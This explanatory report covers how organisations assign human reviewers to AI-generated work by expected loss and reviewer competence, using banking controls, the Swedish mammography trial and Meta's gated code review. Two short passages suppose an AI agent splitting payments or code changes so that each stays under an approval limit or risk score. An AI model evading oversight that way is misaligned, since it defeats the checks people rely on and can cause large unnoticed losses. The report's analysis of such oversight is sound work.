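# Assigning Human Reviewers to AI Work by Risk and Competence

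## Human review of AI work and the banking practice of dual control

Human review of AI work means a person checks what an AI system has drafted, decided or proposed, usually before it takes effect. Few organisations can check everything with equal care, so they have to decide which outputs get a reviewer, who that reviewer should be, and when a second one is worth paying for. Banks faced a version of this problem long before AI, because a single payment error can cost a lot of money, and much of the vocabulary of human review comes from banking.

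The Financial Stability Board coordinates national financial authorities. Its consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), describes a regional bank's "AI Approver Assistant", which extracts figures from a small company's financial documents, writes the narrative for the credit proposal and flags possible risks. A human credit approver works from its output. The bank put the accuracy of the data extraction at over 80%, so the approver cannot assume the figures are correct. If that percentage refers to individual figures, a file with thirty of them could contain five or six errors.

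The approver can approve the file, correct it, reject it, or escalate it to someone with more authority or knowledge. She can go wrong by missing an error or by raising a false alarm, which means rejecting or sending back correct work. Suppose 1,000 files reach her and 50 contain a serious error. If she stops 40 of those, her detection rate is 80% and ten bad files go through. If she also sends back 19 of the 950 sound files, she has raised 19 false alarms, each of which causes rework and delay and may lose a customer. She can easily reduce one kind of mistake by making more of the other. For example, she would miss no errors if she rejected every file. A correction can also be a false alarm, and a serious one, when she replaces a right figure with a wrong one.

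### The controls banks already use

Banks treat a misdirected payment as an operational risk. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, defines this in its current guidelines, *Operational risk* (2026), as the risk of loss from "inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems" or from outside events. The definition includes legal risk but excludes strategic and reputational risk. If a bank makes a sound loan to a company that later fails, the result is a credit loss rather than an operational one.

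The Basel Committee's *Revisions to the principles for the sound management of operational risk* (2021) is the latest update to principles that the Committee first issued in 2003. According to its history of the principles, a 2014 review found that banks had not adequately implemented several of them, which shows that people do not always carry out the controls in the rulebook.

The simplest of these controls splits a task between a maker, who prepares the work, and a checker, who must verify it before it takes effect. For a payment, one clerk enters the details, and another compares them with the customer's instruction and releases the money. Dual control, also known as the four-eyes principle, is the rule that no one can complete a consequential action alone. It does not guarantee a correct payment, as Citibank's errors showed.

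Segregation of duties applies the same idea to whole jobs. The employee who releases payments should not also reconcile the accounts, because she could then hide her own mistakes or theft. The Basel Committee identifies concealment as the danger, which explains some controls that would seem odd if honest mistakes were the only concern. Its list of traditional controls includes a holiday policy that keeps staff away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks, which is long enough for a stand-in to discover whatever the absent employee was hiding.

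Approval limits tie authority to rank. A loan officer might approve loans up to $50,000 and a branch manager up to $500,000, while a committee decides on anything larger. (These amounts are invented; each bank sets its own.) This reserves senior people's time for loans where a mistake would cost most. The Committee wants banks to establish clearly who may approve what, and to track exceptions and management overrides, since a limit that managers routinely waive provides little control.

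Above the single transaction sits a structure that banks call the three lines of defence:

- The first line is the business unit itself. It owns the risk, sets up the controls and reports what they fail to catch. The credit approver belongs here.
- The second line is an independent risk function. It writes the standards, forms its own view of whether the first line's controls work, and challenges the business unit where they don't.
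- The third line is independent assurance, usually internal audit. It examines the other two, including whether the second line is as independent as it should be.

The "second line" in a bank is the risk function, which checks whether the people who review loan files are catching problems. People sometimes mistake it for a second reviewer, but it may never open an individual file. A small bank can manage without a separate risk department by separating duties and having someone independent review the process.

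If an AI agent prepares a payment and one employee releases it, there is a maker and a checker, but only one person. The Basel Committee describes dual controls as a process with "two or more separate entities (usually persons) operating in concert", and the word "usually" leaves some room to count the agent as the second entity. If both entities must be people, the bank has lost its dual control, because one employee can now move the money without a colleague taking part. The control is weaker still if that employee also wrote the agent's instructions, since she is then checking the answer to her own request. For agents that execute transactions above a certain value, the Financial Stability Board lists human approval and dual authorisation as separate options. A bank that has replaced a human maker with an agent and kept the checker has a single human review, and should probably describe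 it that way.

### Forms of human oversight

Approving every output is only one way to use reviewers, and the Financial Stability Board sets out others. The final version of its 12 voluntary practices, dated October 2026, still includes human oversight, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). The options differ mainly in when a person reviews the work, and therefore in which errors get out before review.

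One form of review requires a person to approve every output before it takes effect. The Board suggests this where accuracy matters more than speed, such as in approving health insurance claims. It is the most expensive form and in principle offers the most protection, but only if reviewers examine what they approve.

Intervention by exception lets the system run and calls in a person when it detects a trigger, such as a low confidence score or a chatbot customer who sounds frustrated. This saves a lot of labour. Its weakness is the trigger, because a wrong output with a high confidence score never reaches a person.

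In periodic sampling, people spot-check a share of the outputs. This is a good way to estimate how often a system errs, but it does little to protect any particular customer. Suppose one output in 200 is wrong. A random sample of 100 then has about a 39% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.995^100), and raising that chance to 95% takes a sample of about 600. With either sample size, most of the bad outputs are outside the sample and have already taken effect.

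An appeal takes place after a decision, when the person affected objects. The Board's example is a customer who contests a loan refusal. Appeals find only the errors that hurt someone who notices and complains, so a bank may well receive appeals from applicants it wrongly refused but will not receive them from those it wrongly accepted.

A stop mechanism lets people halt the system or return it to human operation in stages. Firms can use one to disable algorithmic trading. It limits how long a failure lasts, but someone must first notice the problem, and stopping the system does not correct cases that have already gone through.

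Organisations combine these forms of oversight, and the Board adds two more. People can set limits on what an agent may do, and monitoring software can raise alerts for people to answer. The Board considers any combination meaningful only if the people involved have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It lists the belief that human involvement alone ensures effective oversight as a common misconception about AI.

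### Why reviewers are scarce

Every form except the stop mechanism assumes that somebody has time to read. Reviewers used to have that time because makers worked slowly. An analyst who needs a day to write a credit proposal cannot write them faster than a colleague can read them. At the regional bank with the approver assistant, the time to generate a preliminary proposal fell from more than a day to 15 minutes.

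A large international insurer in the same collection of cases receives about 4,000 requests a month for preliminary underwriting assessments. Simple assessments used to take one business day and complex ones two or three. The AI system now drafts each assessment in about 45 seconds, and the underwriting team reviews it. The case study doesn't include the most useful figure, which is how long the review takes. Producing 4,000 drafts takes 50 hours of machine time. If an underwriter needs ten minutes to check each one, the reviews take about 667 hours, or the full working month of four or five people.

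Patrick Hall, chief AI officer at the George Washington University School of Business, gives a harsher example in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, in which an agent prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person spends 11 hours verifying them. The figures are illustrative, but if review takes that long, it cancels all the time saved and the bank would do better to have a person write the documents.

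Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, puts the constraint into one line. Substantive review is possible only if

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time that one output needs at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available. When the left side outgrows the right, either some outputs go unread or reviewers read everything faster. If p is the probability that an output contains an error and d is the detection rate, then V × p × (1 − d) errors get past the reviewers in each period.

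More errors can get through even when the AI improves. If a new model halves the error rate and the bank responds by tripling the volume, the number of missed errors rises by half, even if reviewers catch the same share of errors as before. They will probably catch a smaller share, because they have a third of the time for each file. Naito points to evidence from patent offices, where promotions cut the hours that examiners have for each application. The promoted examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less often valid. An organisation normally sees only the errors that its reviewers catch (V × p × d), so a falling count can mean either better drafts or less attentive reviewers.

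On Naito's assumptions, if review load grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise fixed, hiring enough reviewers to double capacity delays the overload by 2.6 years.

How far this applies to banks is less clear. Naito presents the constraint as an uncalibrated hypothesis and limits the argument to places where anyone may submit, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. The Japan Patent Office, for example, received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the November figure, and the trade press linked the jump to AI-assisted drafting. A bank, by contrast, largely decides how much work its agents produce, so it could limit them to the pace of its reviewers. Hall expects commercial pressure against doing so, because agents plus people cost more than agents alone.

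### What changes when the maker is a machine

AI changes the volume of work to be checked and, less obviously, what the errors look like. A human maker who doesn't understand the work often leaves signs of it, such as a gap in the file or a question in the margin, and an experienced checker learns to slow down there. A language model can put an invented figure in the same tidy paragraph as a correct one. Naito cites research in which people tended to judge text true when it was easy to process. Naito also cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted at two computer-science conferences in 2025, all of which had passed expert review, contained at least two references that were probably invented.

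Bankers seem to know about the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own judgement. American Banker reports that the information company Wolters Kluwer asked 230 US bank professionals to name the greatest human risk to their AI safety framework. Automation bias was the most common answer, at 34%.

An AI system that misreads one type of invoice may misread every invoice of that type, whereas ten clerks would tend to make different mistakes. The Basel Committee says that automated processes are less prone to error than manual ones, though this is truer of a program that adds up columns than of a model that writes prose. The Committee also says that automation brings risks of its own, and repeated error is a large one. Approval limits can miss it because they apply to single transactions. If a bank requires human approval only for payments above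 $1,000, an agent can send a thousand payments of $900 to the wrong accounts, and the bank loses $900,000 without anyone having approved a payment.

Repetition changes the odds for the reviewer too. If a reviewer detects 80% of errors, about 20 out of 100 unrelated errors get through. If all 100 are the same error, which the reviewer either recognises or doesn't, there is an 80% chance that none get through and a 20% chance that they all do. The average is the same, but the worst case is five times as bad. However, catching a repeated error once can fix every case, provided that the reviewer reports the pattern and doesn't just correct the file in front of her.

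What counts as one output also matters here. Another bank in the Financial Stability Board's collection runs an agent that proposes rules for detecting fraud, and its analysts approve every new rule before it goes live. The analysts therefore approve every output, but the bank processes millions of payments a day, so carelessly approving one rule could do more damage than carelessly approving many single payments.

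Whether an output should have no reviewer, one or two depends on three quantities. The first is the total harm an error would cause across all the cases it affects. The second is the share of errors the reviewer catches in that kind of work, which few organisations can know without testing. The third is the number of outputs a reviewer can examine in a given period before that share starts to fall.

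## Rating AI outputs by what an error would cost

An unreviewed output costs an organisation p × L on average, where p is again the probability of an error and L is the loss if the error gets through. A review with detection rate d reduces that to p × (1 − d) × L, but it adds c, the cost of the review itself. So review is worth its cost when

p × L × d > c

The table applies this to three outputs at an imaginary bank. All the numbers are illustrative.

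| Output | p | L | d | Benefit of review (p × L × d) | Cost of review (c) | Review each one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email to a customer | 2% | $50 | 0.7 | $0.70 | $3 | No |
| Summary of loan covenants | 2% | $20,000 | 0.7 | $280 | $60 | Yes |
| Payment | 0.1% | $1,000,000 | 0.7 | $700 | $150 | Yes |

A covenant is a condition in a loan agreement, such as a ceiling on the borrower's debt, and a bank that relies on a wrong summary can miss a breach. The email and the summary are equally likely to contain an error, but only the summary, of the two, needs a reviewer. The payment should get the most expensive review even though it is the most reliable of the three. If the bank put its reviewers wherever the AI was least accurate, the payment would get the least review.

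Nobody knows p and d exactly, so it helps to calculate the error rate above which review is worth its cost. This break-even rate is c / (L × d), which comes to 8.6% for the email, 0.43% for the summary and 0.02% for the payment. Even if the bank had overestimated the summary's error rate or underestimated the email's by a factor of four, it would still be right to review the summary and not the email.

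*Act or Escalate?* (2026), which studies when language-model agents should hand a decision to a person, derives nearly the same threshold. In its model, an agent should do so when its chance of being right falls below 1 − c/L. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) applies the same trade-off to content moderation and calculates the cost of a review as the reviewer's time multiplied by her hourly rate. Both papers assume that people catch every error sent to them, which means d = 1. For the covenant summary, this assumption makes little difference if reviewers actually catch 70% of errors. If they catch only 10%, though, the break-even error rate rises to 3%, and reviewing summaries with a 2% error rate loses money.

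The rule also leaves out the cost of false alarms, which should be included in c. If the reviewer wrongly sends back 2% of sound summaries and each costs $200 to redo, a review costs about $64 rather than $60. False alarms could add much more to the cost of reviewing an urgent payment, where a day's delay can trigger a penalty.

### What goes into the loss

A transaction's face amount is the easiest part of L to read, but it can be a poor guide to the rest. A bank that sends $1 million to the wrong account may recover most of it and lose only the remainder, plus staff time, interest and perhaps a penalty. A letter that mentions no money can cost the bank more than that transfer did if it makes a promise to a customer that the bank must honour.

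The loss from an error depends heavily on whether someone can undo it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, gives a rule under which an agent escalates to a person if its estimated chance of success is too low, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a spending limit. A high confidence score therefore doesn't exempt a dangerous action from review. But the handbook counts sending emails as irreversible, and the expected loss from most emails is far too low to justify review, since a second email can usually correct a mistake. Irreversibility should probably raise L rather than trigger review by itself, except where nobody can put an upper limit on the loss.

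Losses also grow the longer an error goes undetected. Suppose an AI system enters the wrong interest rate on a loan and the borrower pays $40 a month too much. If a monthly reconciliation finds the mistake, the bank owes $40. If nobody finds it for three years, the bank owes $1,440 plus interest, or over $7 million if the same wrong rate went into 5,000 loans. A cheap check that finds errors soon after release can lower L enough to make an expensive check before release unnecessary.

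Repetition can also change what the bank should review. Suppose the $50 email error is in a template that the AI drafts once and the bank sends to 10,000 customers. L is now $500,000, and with the same p and d, a review of the template is worth $7,000. The bank should review the template carefully and not review the individual emails.

An average can hide the losses that matter most. The $20,000 average for a covenant error could mean that 99 errors in 100 cost $10,000 and one costs $1,010,000. A bank that has had only 30 such errors has a 74% chance (0.99^30) of never having had the $1,010,000 one, in which case it would estimate L at $10,000 from its own history.

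### From losses to tiers

Nobody can estimate the loss from an error (L) separately for every email, so organisations sort outputs into risk tiers and give everything in a tier the same level of review. Banks can reuse tools they built for human work.

In a risk and control self-assessment, the people who run a process list what could go wrong and rate how likely each failure is and how much harm it would do. They usually rate each failure twice, once as if no controls existed (the inherent risk) and once with the controls in place (the residual risk). Reviewer assignments should be based on the inherent rating, because the residual rating already assumes that review works. A bank that relied on the residual rating could stop reviewing a process that looked safe only because people were reviewing it.

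Self-assessments are opinions, and people agree only moderately about which of an agent's actions are risky. Banks therefore compare self-assessments with loss records, which are databases of the amount, date and cause of past errors. If managers rate invoice errors as trivial but the records show $300,000 in losses from them last year, the managers should change their rating. But loss records often omit near misses, tend to understate rare and very large losses, and contain no history for a new AI system.

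An approval limit turns these judgements into a rule that software can apply. If a misdirected payment loses its full value, the smallest payment worth reviewing is c / (p × d), or about $214,000 using the figures in the first table. If the bank normally recovers 90% of the money, the limit rises tenfold, to about $2.1 million. A bank might reasonably set a much lower limit, because approval also guards against theft, and a thief who knows the limit can take any amount below it.

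The boundaries between tiers can come from the same arithmetic. Suppose 2% of outputs contain an error, and the bank can choose between a $3 glance that catches 30% of errors and a $60 full check that catches 70%. The glance pays for itself once L passes $500. The full check costs $57 more and catches a further 40% of errors, so it is worth the upgrade once L passes about $7,100. With round numbers, a scheme of four tiers might look like this:

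| Tier | Loss if an error gets through | Examples | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under $500 | Routine email to one customer | No individual review; staff read a monthly sample |
| 2 | $500 to $7,000 | Refund of a disputed fee | One person checks the main facts |
| 3 | $7,000 to $250,000 | Covenant summary | One qualified person checks everything against the source |
| 4 | Over $250,000, or no clear upper limit | Large payment, email template, fraud-detection rule | Two people must approve |

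The loss in the table is the total across every case an error affects, so an email template belongs in tier 4 and each email that uses it belongs in tier 1. The $250,000 boundary is a policy choice, since the value of a second reviewer depends on what the first one misses. The lower boundaries assume a 2% error rate, so a process with a very different rate needs its own lower boundaries.

### How tiering goes wrong

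A maker can split a large case into small ones. The agent in the earlier example that sent a thousand payments of $900 never reached its bank's $1,000 limit. An agent could split payments without bad intent if developers reward it for finishing tasks quickly, because small payments go through without a wait. The usual defence is to add up everything that one agent sends, or that one payee receives, over a day or a week and apply the limit to the total.

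Tiering also fails when whoever does the work also sets its tier. An employee rating her own files has a reason to pick a low tier, such as a deadline. A model doesn't have that incentive, but whatever caused it to make an error can also cause it to rate the output as routine. If it mistakes an unusual personal guarantee for a standard clause, it will probably not flag the contract as unusual. It is safer to base the tier on facts that the maker can't alter, such as the amount or the type of document, or to have a separate system set it.

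Small errors can add up to a large loss even when the bank is right not to review each one. If it sends 100,000 emails a month and 2% contain a $50 error, it loses $100,000 a month. Reviewing every email would cost $300,000 and save only $70,000. But someone should still try to reduce the loss, and the monthly sample helps by showing which prompt or data source needs fixing. An organisation should therefore total the expected loss for each tier.

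### Confidence scores

Intervention by exception often relies on the model's confidence, which is at best an estimate of p and doesn't measure L. A single cut-off applies the same threshold to a $50 email and a $1 million payment, although their break-even error rates in the example above differ by a factor of 400.

The scores can also be wrong. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a guide for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), lists misstated confidence among the common failings of language models. In the model behind *Act or Escalate?*, expected cost rises with the size of the misstatement. Suppose an AI system puts the chance of error in a covenant summary at 0.3%, just under the break-even rate, when the true chance is 2%. The bank skips the review and loses $400 on average, whereas with the review it would have lost $180, including the reviewer's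 time.

*Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, November 2026) reported how much a confidence rule can depend on set-up details unrelated to risk. Yorke had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to the British Prime Minister into 21 policy topics, and compared its labels with those of human coders. She ran the task in eight configurations that different organisations might reasonably choose. The prompts differed, for instance, in whether they gave examples or told the model to reason before answering. She counted any output with a confidence score below 0.99 as flagged for review.

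The eight configurations were about equally accurate, at between 68.2% and 70.3%, but the share of outputs flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. The rule was useful in the default configuration, where it flagged 36.0% of outputs, including about two-thirds of the apparent errors. Accuracy among the rest was 83.6%, compared with 69.6% overall. When the model reasoned step by step, the rule flagged only 0.9% of outputs, and accuracy among the rest was 68.7%, almost the same as for the full set. The review queue would have shrunk from about 430 questions to 11, which a manager could easily have mistaken for progress even though accuracy had barely changed.

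The explanation is partly technical. Yorke took the score from the probability of a topic code at one point in the model's output. When the model reasoned first, that point could come before its final answer, so the near-perfect scores may have had little to do with confidence in the label. A better way of extracting the score might have flagged more of the errors, but an organisation could make the same mistake by adding a reasoning step to a prompt without changing the rest of its system.

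The experiment covers one task and one model, and because the review was hypothetical, there is no data on what reviewers would have caught. Some of the human labels are also debatable. For example, the coders filed a question about a women's refuge in financial crisis under law and crime, while three configurations labelled it social welfare.

Some organisations use agreement between several runs in place of a confidence score. All eight configurations of the model gave the same label on 908 questions. That label matched the human coders' label 79.0% of the time and differed from it in the other 191 cases.

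### The Swedish mammography trial

The best field test of risk-based review comes from breast screening. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), researchers in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard or to screening in which AI scored the risk of each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total.

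*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results in January 2026, adding the interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

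| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had set the limit for an acceptable result at 20% worse, so the trial showed that the new system was not meaningfully worse on this measure, but not that it was better. The last row of the table gives the radiologists' detection rate, which the researchers could calculate because missed cancers eventually come to light.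 A bank may never learn about a wrong figure in a credit file.

The sorting accounts for the saving in work, but the extra 76 cancers probably came mostly from the software's marks and risk scores. The software marked suspicious areas on images with scores of 8 or more, and radiologists turned the marks on after a first look. They could see the risk score throughout, which Hernström and colleagues intended to make them more alert to high-risk images and less prone to false alarms on the others. The sorting is a less likely explanation because a radiologist is unlikely to find more cancers just because a colleague no longer reads the same image.

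The risk score was also weakest on the cancers that people miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a retrospective study of Norwegian data, tested the software version used in the Swedish trial. That version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. Some interval cancers are too small to see at screening, or not there yet, so no score could catch them all. A newer version raised the share for cancers found at screening to 93.5% but left the share for interval cancers about the same. If errors in office work behave similarly, a risk score will be better at finding the errors a reviewer would have noticed anyway than the ones a reviewer would miss.

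Screening programmes outside the trial have had similar results. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, reports that the detection rate in Denmark's programme rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings with AI support, while readers' workload fell by a third. In a German study of 463,094 women, the rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither programme assigned women at random, so other differences may explain part of the gain.

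It is uncertain how much of this carries over to AI that drafts and decides. The Swedish software sorted X-rays that it had not produced, so whether a tumour was present did not depend on how well the software worked. When the same model writes a credit summary and scores its risk, one misunderstanding can cause both an error in the summary and a low risk score. The trial also had at least one radiologist read every image, so it supports moving people from tier 4 to tier 3 but provides no evidence for tier 1, where outputs go out unread. It used one company's software and 16 radiologists, in a country that recalls few women to begin with. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) points out that none of the trial's three reports measured deaths from breast cancer or the treatment of harmless tumours.

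### Gating code changes at Meta

Software companies are closer to the office case, because AI now produces much of the work that needs review. Meta has published the most detailed results. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that code changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, with AI agents responsible for over 80% of the increase, while the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

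Meta's approach is based on a model that predicts how likely a change is to cause an outage. Such a model has to beat random selection, which would catch about 10% of outages by holding back 10% of changes (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024, *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*). The company used to rely on engineers' judgement at sensitive times such as the holiday season. Experts listed the files they considered critical, and anyone who wanted to change one had to justify it. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) tested that method on past data. The method held back 27.3% of changes and caught 38% of those that had caused outages, which is only modestly better than chance. A statistical model that held back the same number caught 60.8%.

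In the winter 2023 freeze, Meta used the model to hold back 16% of changes. Engineers released 42% more changes than in the previous year's freeze and had 52% fewer outages. The comparison had no control group, so other improvements at Meta may account for some of the difference. One of the model's strongest predictors is the number of files in a change, so an engineer or agent may be able to lower the score by splitting a large change into small ones.

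Holding back a risky change is a cautious use of a risk score. Meta has since gone further and used the score to release some changes with no human review. Adams and colleagues describe how a change from an AI agent qualifies:

- It must not touch certain kinds of code, including code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on financial reporting. No risk score overrides this.
- Its source, which is a stored set of instructions for one kind of edit, must have a clean record. That means no outages in the past 60 days, few reversals, few rejections by people, and enough released changes for the record to mean something.
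- Its predicted risk must be low enough. Trusted sources qualify if the change is among the safest 50%, and others if it is among the safest 20%.
- A separate language model must read the change, find no warning signs and report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

Meta also sets a daily cap of between 10 and 2,000 changes for each source, and holds approved changes for a while so that a person can still reject them. Edits made by a fixed program without a language model skip the individual checks because engineers have already reviewed the program, just as reviewers can check the email template instead of each email.

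The system had reviewed 535,290 changes and released 331,720 of them by the time of the paper. Engineers later reversed these changes a third as often as others, and they caused outages at a fiftieth of the rate. (The paper also says that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%", but nothing can fall by more than 100%, so it is hard to know what that figure means.)

These numbers are less impressive than they look, because the system selects changes it predicts will be safe, and those would have caused fewer outages under human review too. To measure what reviewers would have added, Meta would have to send a random share of the qualifying changes to people and compare the results. The closest evidence in the paper is a footnote reporting that experts examined the outages and judged that a human reviewer would not have detected any of them. If they are right, d was close to zero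 for those errors and review would have been wasted on them, but Meta built the system and made this judgement in hindsight.

For a bank, the most useful idea here is probably to predict serious errors rather than all errors. Meta trained its score on outages, so it estimates the chance of an error that causes one, whereas a confidence score at best estimates the chance of any error. A bank with enough loss records could train a score on them in the same way. It would have more reason than Meta to be careful about acting on the score, because Meta runs automated tests, releases changes in stages and can reverse a bad one, while a bank can't reverse a loan refusal that sent the customer to a competitor.

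## Matching reviewers to the work by competence

To stop an error, a reviewer needs to understand the subject, know how the AI system tends to fail, and have the authority to hold the work back and enough time to examine it. Organisations often promise a "human in the loop" without deciding which of these the human should have. Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim, writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, separate the first three and argue that the right person depends on the purpose of the review. A reviewer checking accuracy should know the subject, and one checking compliance with a law on automated decisions should know that law. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, also include the time available.

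Suppose an AI system summarises a loan agreement and reports that the borrower's debt may not exceed 4.0 times its yearly earnings. The borrower's debt is 3.8 times its earnings, so it seems to comply. But last year the bank and the borrower signed an amendment that lowered the ceiling to 3.5, and the system missed it because it reads only the main agreement in each folder. Four different reviewers could let this summary through:

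- A trainee compares the summary with the main agreement, finds 4.0 in both and approves it. She doesn't know that lenders often change covenants by amendment.
- A lawyer knows about amendments but assumes that the system read the whole folder. She checks the wording of the clause, which is correct.
- A colleague who knows about the system's blind spot finds the amendment. However, the software only lets her leave a comment, and the loan officer sends out the summary without reading it.
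- A manager could reject the summary and knows where to look, but she has four minutes for each file, and this folder takes twenty to read.

Strength in one requirement doesn't make up for a gap in another. The lawyer could be the best in the country and still approve the summary. If a bank meets each requirement in 90% of its reviews, and the gaps occur independently, it meets all four in only 66% of them (0.9^4). So the easiest way to improve a review is often to work on the requirement it meets least well. A one-page note about the unread amendments would help the lawyer more than another law course.

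A reviewer may also have the authority to reject work but avoid using it because her manager complains about every delay. Gaube and colleagues list willingness to intervene separately from permission to do so.

### Knowing how the system fails

Job titles usually reflect subject knowledge and authority, so knowledge of the system's failures is probably the easiest requirement to overlook. It may not carry over from one system to another either. *PHYRD* (2026), a test of whether AI models can reproduce and extend research in theoretical physics, sorts their wrong answers by type. The table gives the share of each type for three models on the reproduction tasks, rounded to whole percentages:

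| Model | Wrong answers | Conceptual | Derivation | Calculation | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31 | 13% | 0% | 23% | 65% |
| GLM-5.2 | 47 | 23% | 6% | 62% | 9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 44% | 4% | 44% | 7% |

About two-thirds of GPT-5.6 Sol's wrong answers left out a required result or argument, compared with 7% of Kimi K2.6's. A reviewer who had learned from reviewing GLM-5.2's work to redo the algebra would often check for the wrong kind of error if her employer switched to GPT-5.6 Sol. Omissions are also hard to spot because she has to know what should have been there.

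The pattern of errors can change even when the model stays the same. On the discovery tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol made nine calculation errors without tools and two with them, while its conceptual errors rose from two to four. These counts are too small to prove much, but an organisation that gives its system new tools should probably update what it tells reviewers to look for.

### Competence by type of error

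A single score for a reviewer doesn't show what she is good at. The table gives hypothetical detection rates for two reviewers who check credit files.

| Reviewer | Arithmetic errors | Legal errors | Credit-judgement errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior analyst | 85% | 30% | 25% |
| Senior credit officer | 60% | 45% | 80% |

Suppose that out of 100 errors in these files, 60 are arithmetic, 20 are legal and 20 are in credit judgement. The analyst catches 62 and the credit officer 61, so they look about equally good. But if the average arithmetic error costs $2,000, the average legal error $30,000 and the average error in credit judgement $50,000, the analyst prevents losses of $532,000 and the credit officer $1,142,000. For a batch of invoices, where nearly all the errors are arithmetic, the analyst would be better and cheaper. Both miss more than half of the legal errors, so the bank should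 send unusual agreements to a lawyer.

The rule for deciding whether review is worth its cost also applies to choosing a reviewer. Each reviewer's total is the sum of p × L × d across the types of error, using her own detection rate for each type, minus the cost of her time. The reviewer with the highest total should get the work, if she is free.

Audit firms have long had more senior colleagues review the working papers in which auditors record their tests. Researchers distinguish mechanical errors, such as a wrong total, from conceptual ones, such as a test that doesn't address the risk. In a 1999 experiment, senior auditors identified conceptual errors more accurately than junior staff did, but the junior staff were more accurate on mechanical errors. When the researchers combined individual results into groups, a junior and a senior together did better than two seniors.

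*Error Detection by Industry-Specialized Teams during Sequential Audit Review* found that seniors caught more mechanical errors and managers caught more conceptual ones, but only when the auditors worked in the industry they specialised in. A bank should therefore be careful about assuming that a manager who is good at reviewing property loans will also be good at reviewing shipping loans.

It makes more sense to choose reviewers by the errors they catch and let them report anything they find than to have each one look only for the errors she is best at finding. The auditing literature advised specialising in this way, and Bamber and Ramsay (1997) tested the advice in *An Investigation of the Effects of Specialization in Audit Workpaper Review*. Their article for practitioners, *Workpaper Reviews*, reports that specialised reviews don't improve efficiency. One possible reason is that a reviewer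 has to read most of the file whichever errors she is looking for.

Organisations can't learn these detection rates by asking the reviewers. *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* (2005) found that audit reviewers were overconfident in their judgements about errors, and that seniors were no better calibrated than junior staff. In audit experiments, reviewers rarely catch more than half of the seeded errors, which researchers put in the papers on purpose.

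### Experience and seniority

A randomised simulation trial with nurses, published in March 2026, suggests that years of experience are a poor substitute for a measured detection rate. Hospitals around the world have two nurses check some medicines before a patient receives them. The trial compared a check by one nurse with independent double-checking, in which two nurses separately check details such as the drug and the dose.

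The researchers recruited 82 nurses from two children's hospitals and ran 41 two-hour simulations with two nurses in each. The nurses used both methods on sets of medicines with planted errors, and the researchers randomised the order of the methods and the sets. There were 640 opportunities to detect an error across 1,160 doses.

| Nurses | Errors caught by single-checking | Errors caught by independent double-checking |
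|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Early-career (under five years) | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| Experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% |

After statistical adjustment, double-checking raised the detection rate by 11% overall (95% confidence interval 1% to 21%) and by 26% among experienced nurses (11% to 44%). It gave early-career nurses no significant benefit. It also took about five minutes longer per set of medicines.

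Part of the explanation seems to be social loafing, or putting in less effort because someone else shares the responsibility. Early-career nurses caught 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. A hospital that looked only at the overall result might have introduced double-checking everywhere and spent the extra five minutes on pairs of early-career nurses for no gain.

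When working alone, the early-career nurses caught at least as many errors as the experienced ones. The confidence intervals overlap (64% to 81% and 57% to 69%), so this doesn't show that they were better, but it gives a hospital no reason to reserve single checks for experienced staff. The trial was a simulation with far more errors than a normal shift, so detection rates on a real ward could be quite different.

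Many organisations nevertheless rely on rank, usually by requiring a senior person's signature. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon was introducing such a rule for AI-assisted code, which Amazon denied.

*'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays the Financial Times's account of an email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president at Amazon. Under his reported plan, junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes. The Financial Times report followed a series of outages on Amazon's shopping site. According to NDTV, which cites a Business Insider report on internal documents, a fault on March 2 led to about 120,000 lost orders and another on March 5 led to 6.3 million.

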